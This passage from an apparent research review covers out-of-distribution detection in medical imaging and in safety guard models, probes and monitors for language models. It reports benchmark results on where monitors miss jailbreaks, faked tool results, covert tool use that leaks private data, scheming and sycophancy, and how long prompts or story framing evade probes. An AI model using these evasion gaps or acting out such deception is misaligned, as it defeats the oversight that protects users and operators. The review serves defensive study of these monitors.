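A classifier's confidence can also become less useful for identifying its errors when it moves to new data, which is the kind of change an OOD detector is meant to catch. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) tested a classifier that decides which diabetic patients need to see an eye specialist. On images from its own dataset, referring the 73 least certain of 366 left no missed cases among the rest. On a second dataset, referring about the same share left 519 missed cases. For a model trained on the second dataset, referral by uncertainty cut missed cases from 129 to 72, while random referral would have left about 103.

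### Systems in hospitals

BoneXpert, software that estimates the maturity of a child's skeleton from a hand X-ray, runs in more than 200 hospitals and checks its input automatically. It examines 21 bones separately and discards any with an unexpected shape or an estimated age far from the average of the others. If fewer than eight remain, it rejects the image. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* (Martin, Calder and colleagues, 2022) reports that this rule rejected 59 of 14,036 images (0.4%), typically because of abnormal bones, an odd pose or poor quality. Other checks, mostly for excessive sharpening, brought total rejections to 1%.

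To look for undetected errors, researchers selected the 121 of 8,250 images where the software's rating and the original human rating differed by more than 1.8 years. Three doctors rated these again without seeing the earlier results. The software was wrong by more than 1.5 years in six cases, and the original raters were wrong by that much in 72.

This is a good record for a system in routine use, but it doesn't show how many errors the input check prevented, because the researchers did not compare results with the check on and off. The images were also part of the software's training data, and one of the researchers works for its maker. The case for some such check is still strong, because in a test cited by Martin and colleagues, another bone-age system gave ages for shoulder and chest X-rays without warning.

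In *Faster and Better*, four doctors each judged 80 head CT scans as normal or abnormal, with and without an anomaly detector. With the detector, their errors fell from 11 to three in 320 readings. Ten of the original errors were false alarms about normal scans. The detector helped with the diagnosis itself, so the result does not show that a detector can safeguard a classifier. The detector also gave no definite answer on 20 of the scans, all of them normal.

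*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a safeguard on a deployed model. The model outlines the liver on CT scans, which helps doctors plan treatment but is not a diagnosis. The study used past scans from 400 patients at the researchers' own centre and 100 from outside. Three readers judged the outlines and found 18 that needed major correction.

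The best detector compared the outlines drawn by five versions of the network and flagged scans on which they disagreed. It caught all 18 failures but also raised about 68 false alarms, so staff would have had to check 17% of the scans. MSP caught nine failures and the energy score caught four. The researchers call all of these OOD methods, but the best one measures disagreement between the outlines, not how unusual the scan is.

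Eighteen failures is a small sample, and a detector that misses 15% of failures would still catch all 18 about one time in 20. Setting the thresholds also required a separate group of 400 patients, whose scans included 52 failures that a radiologist had to find by hand. Bennett and colleagues warn that the thresholds may work less well after an update to the model, and the hospital would then have to find new failures to reset them.

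## Detectors for text classifiers and language-model monitors

Companies that offer chatbots often run a second model to label prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. OpenAI, for example, uses classifiers to block potentially hazardous questions about biology. It switched them off for the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) so that the testers could examine the underlying model.

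A guard model is a safety classifier that is usually a language model itself. A probe is a much smaller classifier that works on the activations the main model has already computed, so it takes very little extra compute to run. After an alarm, the system can refuse to answer, cut an answer short or send the conversation to a person for review.

### Every text has a correct label

A guard model's labels, "harmful" and "harmless", cover any text, including a request in an unfamiliar language, whereas a cat-and-dog classifier has no correct label for a fox. Nearly all novel inputs to a guard model are therefore cases of covariate shift. Most unusual text is harmless, and the guard model may label it correctly.

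Harmful text can also look ordinary. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble common requests from people defending their own systems. An OOD detector may therefore accept such a request while flagging one that is unusual but harmless.

The meaning of "in distribution" is also less clear. The language model inside a guard model was trained on much of the internet, so few kinds of text are entirely new to it. But it learns which texts to label harmful from a far smaller set of examples, which Feng and colleagues treat as the training distribution. A model trained on many descriptions of deception may still label a deceptive answer as safe if its safety training contained nothing similar.

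### Failures left out of the training set

Existing guard models are hard to test on new kinds of failure because their developers have trained them on vast safety datasets. If researchers find a new failure, developers will probably train the next generation on it. Feng and colleagues avoided both problems by training their own guard models on a narrow set of conversations and testing them on failures that set did not include.

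Their benchmark is called Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD) and is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name. The training data contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, plus about 530,000 general examples of following instructions. The seven test sets contain:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training;
- answers that pretend a missing or failed software tool worked;
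- answers that hide the assistant's use of a tool, for example to send private data to a third party;
- computer code with security holes;
- scheming, in which the assistant recognises that it may be under test and plans for a harmful outcome later;
- extreme flattery of the user, known as sycophancy;
- attempts to control what the user does.

The monitor has to catch harmful behaviour, which is more relevant to safety than recognising which dataset an image came from. Its threshold allows false alarms on 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

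The researchers added OOD scores to the guard model's score:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, without using any of the new failures. One OOD score was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations. The other was perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each successive piece of text, after training on safe conversations. These are the results for a guard model with 9 billion parameters:

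| Unsafe conversations | Caught by guard model alone | Caught with both OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 89.7% |

The guard model caught 91% of familiar failures but an average of only 31% across the seven new kinds. Adding the OOD scores raised that average to 39%. The published averages, 39% without the OOD scores and 46% with them, are higher because they include the familiar failures.

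Most of the gain came from jailbreaks and scheming. The OOD scores hardly helped with deception about tools or insecure code, and no other method in the study caught even 15% of either. Perplexity fails on faked tool results because only a few words are surprising, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them. A sycophantic answer is full of unusual flattery, so its perplexity is higher.

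The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the developers allow. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the best combination raised the published average only from 33.7% to 36.0%. At 2%, adding Mahalanobis distance alone raised it from 44.1% to 56.3%.

Results varied between models too. Adding both OOD scores improved a 27-billion-parameter guard model by only 0.4 percentage points, but the researchers suspect they had trained that model poorly. In another model family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both scores slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter model with no OOD detector (36.7% versus 36.0%).

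Developers could instead train guard models on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues tried this by adding six of the seven new kinds to the training data and testing on the seventh. They compared this guard model with six separate ones, each trained on one of the added kinds. Training on all six clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference to most of the others. More varied training data is therefore useful, but it doesn't reliably prepare a guard model for a failure nobody anticipated.

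### Harmless conversations in Swahili

All the conversations in the seven test sets are unsafe, so flagging one counts as correct even if the detector is responding only to its novelty. To measure the false positives this could cause, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added.

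If one conversation in 100 were harmless but as unfamiliar as these, the Mahalanobis version's overall false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 2%. Half of its false alarms would then fall on that 1% of conversations, which could leave speakers of a less common language almost unable to use the system.

Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the false-alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6% without reducing the average share of unsafe conversations caught. This fix takes little effort once someone has reviewed the alarms and recognised the pattern. But the rate is still well above the 1% target, and other unfamiliar languages, dialects or file formats might each need the same treatment.

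### Treating unusual text as harmful

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for OOD detection in text. They argue that attackers will always find new kinds of harmful prompt, so developers should model what safe prompts look like and flag everything else. Their detector, T3, uses no harmful examples. It uses three language models to turn each prompt into lists of numbers, then checks how closely the prompt's neighbourhood matches that of about 40,000 safe prompts.

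T3's results look excellent on many benchmarks. On a collection of offensive posts, T3 flagged 2% of safe prompts when set to catch 95% of harmful ones, a measure called FPR95 in this study. A guard model called DuoGuard flagged 75%. T3 also did well in more than a dozen languages after training only on English.

But the safe and harmful texts came from different sources, as the familiar and unfamiliar images do in many image benchmarks. In each main test, Ganguly and colleagues took the harmful texts from the benchmark and the safe ones from their own general collection. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the style of a social media post or, in the language tests, by flagging anything not in English, the error that the Swahili conversations exposed in MOOD.

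T3 did much worse on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Its two versions had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.68, compared with 0.84 for DuoGuard. On pairs of preferred and rejected chatbot answers from a single dataset, every method was close to chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of toxic language in the "safe" answers. They conclude that OOD detection works when safe and harmful text are well separated but fails when they overlap, and they recommend combining it with a model that can reason about intent.

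A harmful prompt can be unusual even if it is written to look innocent. The detector T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests disguised as questions from a student. Standard detectors borrowed from image research were much less successful. One of them, ViM, had AUROCs between 0.14 and 0.40 on six sets of harmful prompts, so it usually rated a harmful prompt as more normal than a safe one.

### Guard models and probes on new data

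Ordinary safety classifiers can also fail when the wording changes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful sets, depending on the language model and the training data.

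To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the dangerous part of each harmful prompt but kept its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63–92% of these harmless prompts harmful, but labelled 83–100% of them correctly once they were reworded. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful dataset as well as, or instead of, its meaning.

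Each of these probes learned from only two datasets, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem for production systems. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes trained on a broader safety dataset transferred relatively well to three others, catching most of the harmful text but raising many false alarms. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier of malicious prompts had an AUROC of 0.997 on test examples from the same sources as its training data and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a research competition entry, a safety classifier's score fell further, from 0.834 in validation to 0.448 on the shifted test set.

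Harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart when they concern the same dangerous material. For example, a moderator may need to analyse instructions that a criminal wants to follow. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that probes ranked broad sets of harmful and harmless prompts well but did much worse when the prompts were matched in this way. Resetting the threshold did not remove the errors.

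*CorrectGuard* (2026) applies failure detection to guard models by predicting whether their decisions are correct. On datasets left out of training, the best group of methods was right 10 to 26 percentage points more often than assuming that every decision was correct. These methods use a large language model, so they need much more compute than a small probe.

### Long prompts and the probes in Gemini

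Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind have published unusually detailed tests of probes for a deployed system. The probes were built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the findings informed the probes that Google now runs in its Gemini models. The main problem was that the researchers had trained the probes on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of around a million tokens (words or parts of words), and an attacker can hide one harmful request among many files of ordinary code.

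| Probe | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average over the prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over the prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first two probes average over the whole text, so they miss a small harmful part that barely changes the average in a long text. Perplexity missed faked tool results for the same reason. The third probe scores each text by its most suspicious short passage, which catches far more attacks but gives an innocent prompt many more chances to trigger an alarm. Another design caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

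The researchers chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, partly because attacks are rare. They also tested a fallback in which the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to a larger language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

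The better probe corrects for one known kind of shift but is still vulnerable to others. It missed 42% of attacks that the researchers disguised as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The researchers constructed these attacks, so the figures do not measure how many real attacks the deployed probes stop.

### Monitoring a stream of safety scores

A company can also watch for changes in a safety classifier's scores over many prompts. Jun Wen Leong tests this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Leong's monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a sample from the start of the stream and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks from public collections.

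Across 800 tests of four classifiers, the monitor made a validated detection in 86.8%, meaning that it raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. It eventually raised an alarm in every test, so the other 13.2% failed because of false alarms rather than missed shifts. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window. Across both windows, the average delay for each combination of classifier and kind of shift ranged from about 24 to 94 prompts.

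Leong stresses that these figures measure the detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. The stream switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a perfect classifier would have given higher scores after the switch and set off the alarm, while one that wrongly scored the harmful prompts as low as the harmless ones would not have set it off.

An alarm may have little to do with harm, as one of the five shifts shows. This shift was meant to test harmful passages inside long documents, but the software cut each text to its first 1,000 characters, so the classifiers saw only harmless text in two-thirds of the examples. The monitor still raised alarms because the scores had changed.

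Ordinary variety in prompts can also raise the false-alarm rate. When Leong tested one of the classifiers on a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing and computer code, the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%, but a company would have to repeat this whenever its users' habits changed.

The sudden switch also makes detection easier than it would be in normal use, where harmful prompts are a small share of the traffic. In a simulation with a steady mixture, the 100-score monitor detected the change in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of prompts were shifted. The cumulative sum method described earlier could detect a 4% share, but took about 930 prompts. Its false-alarm rate on varied traffic is uncertain because two test runs gave conflicting results.
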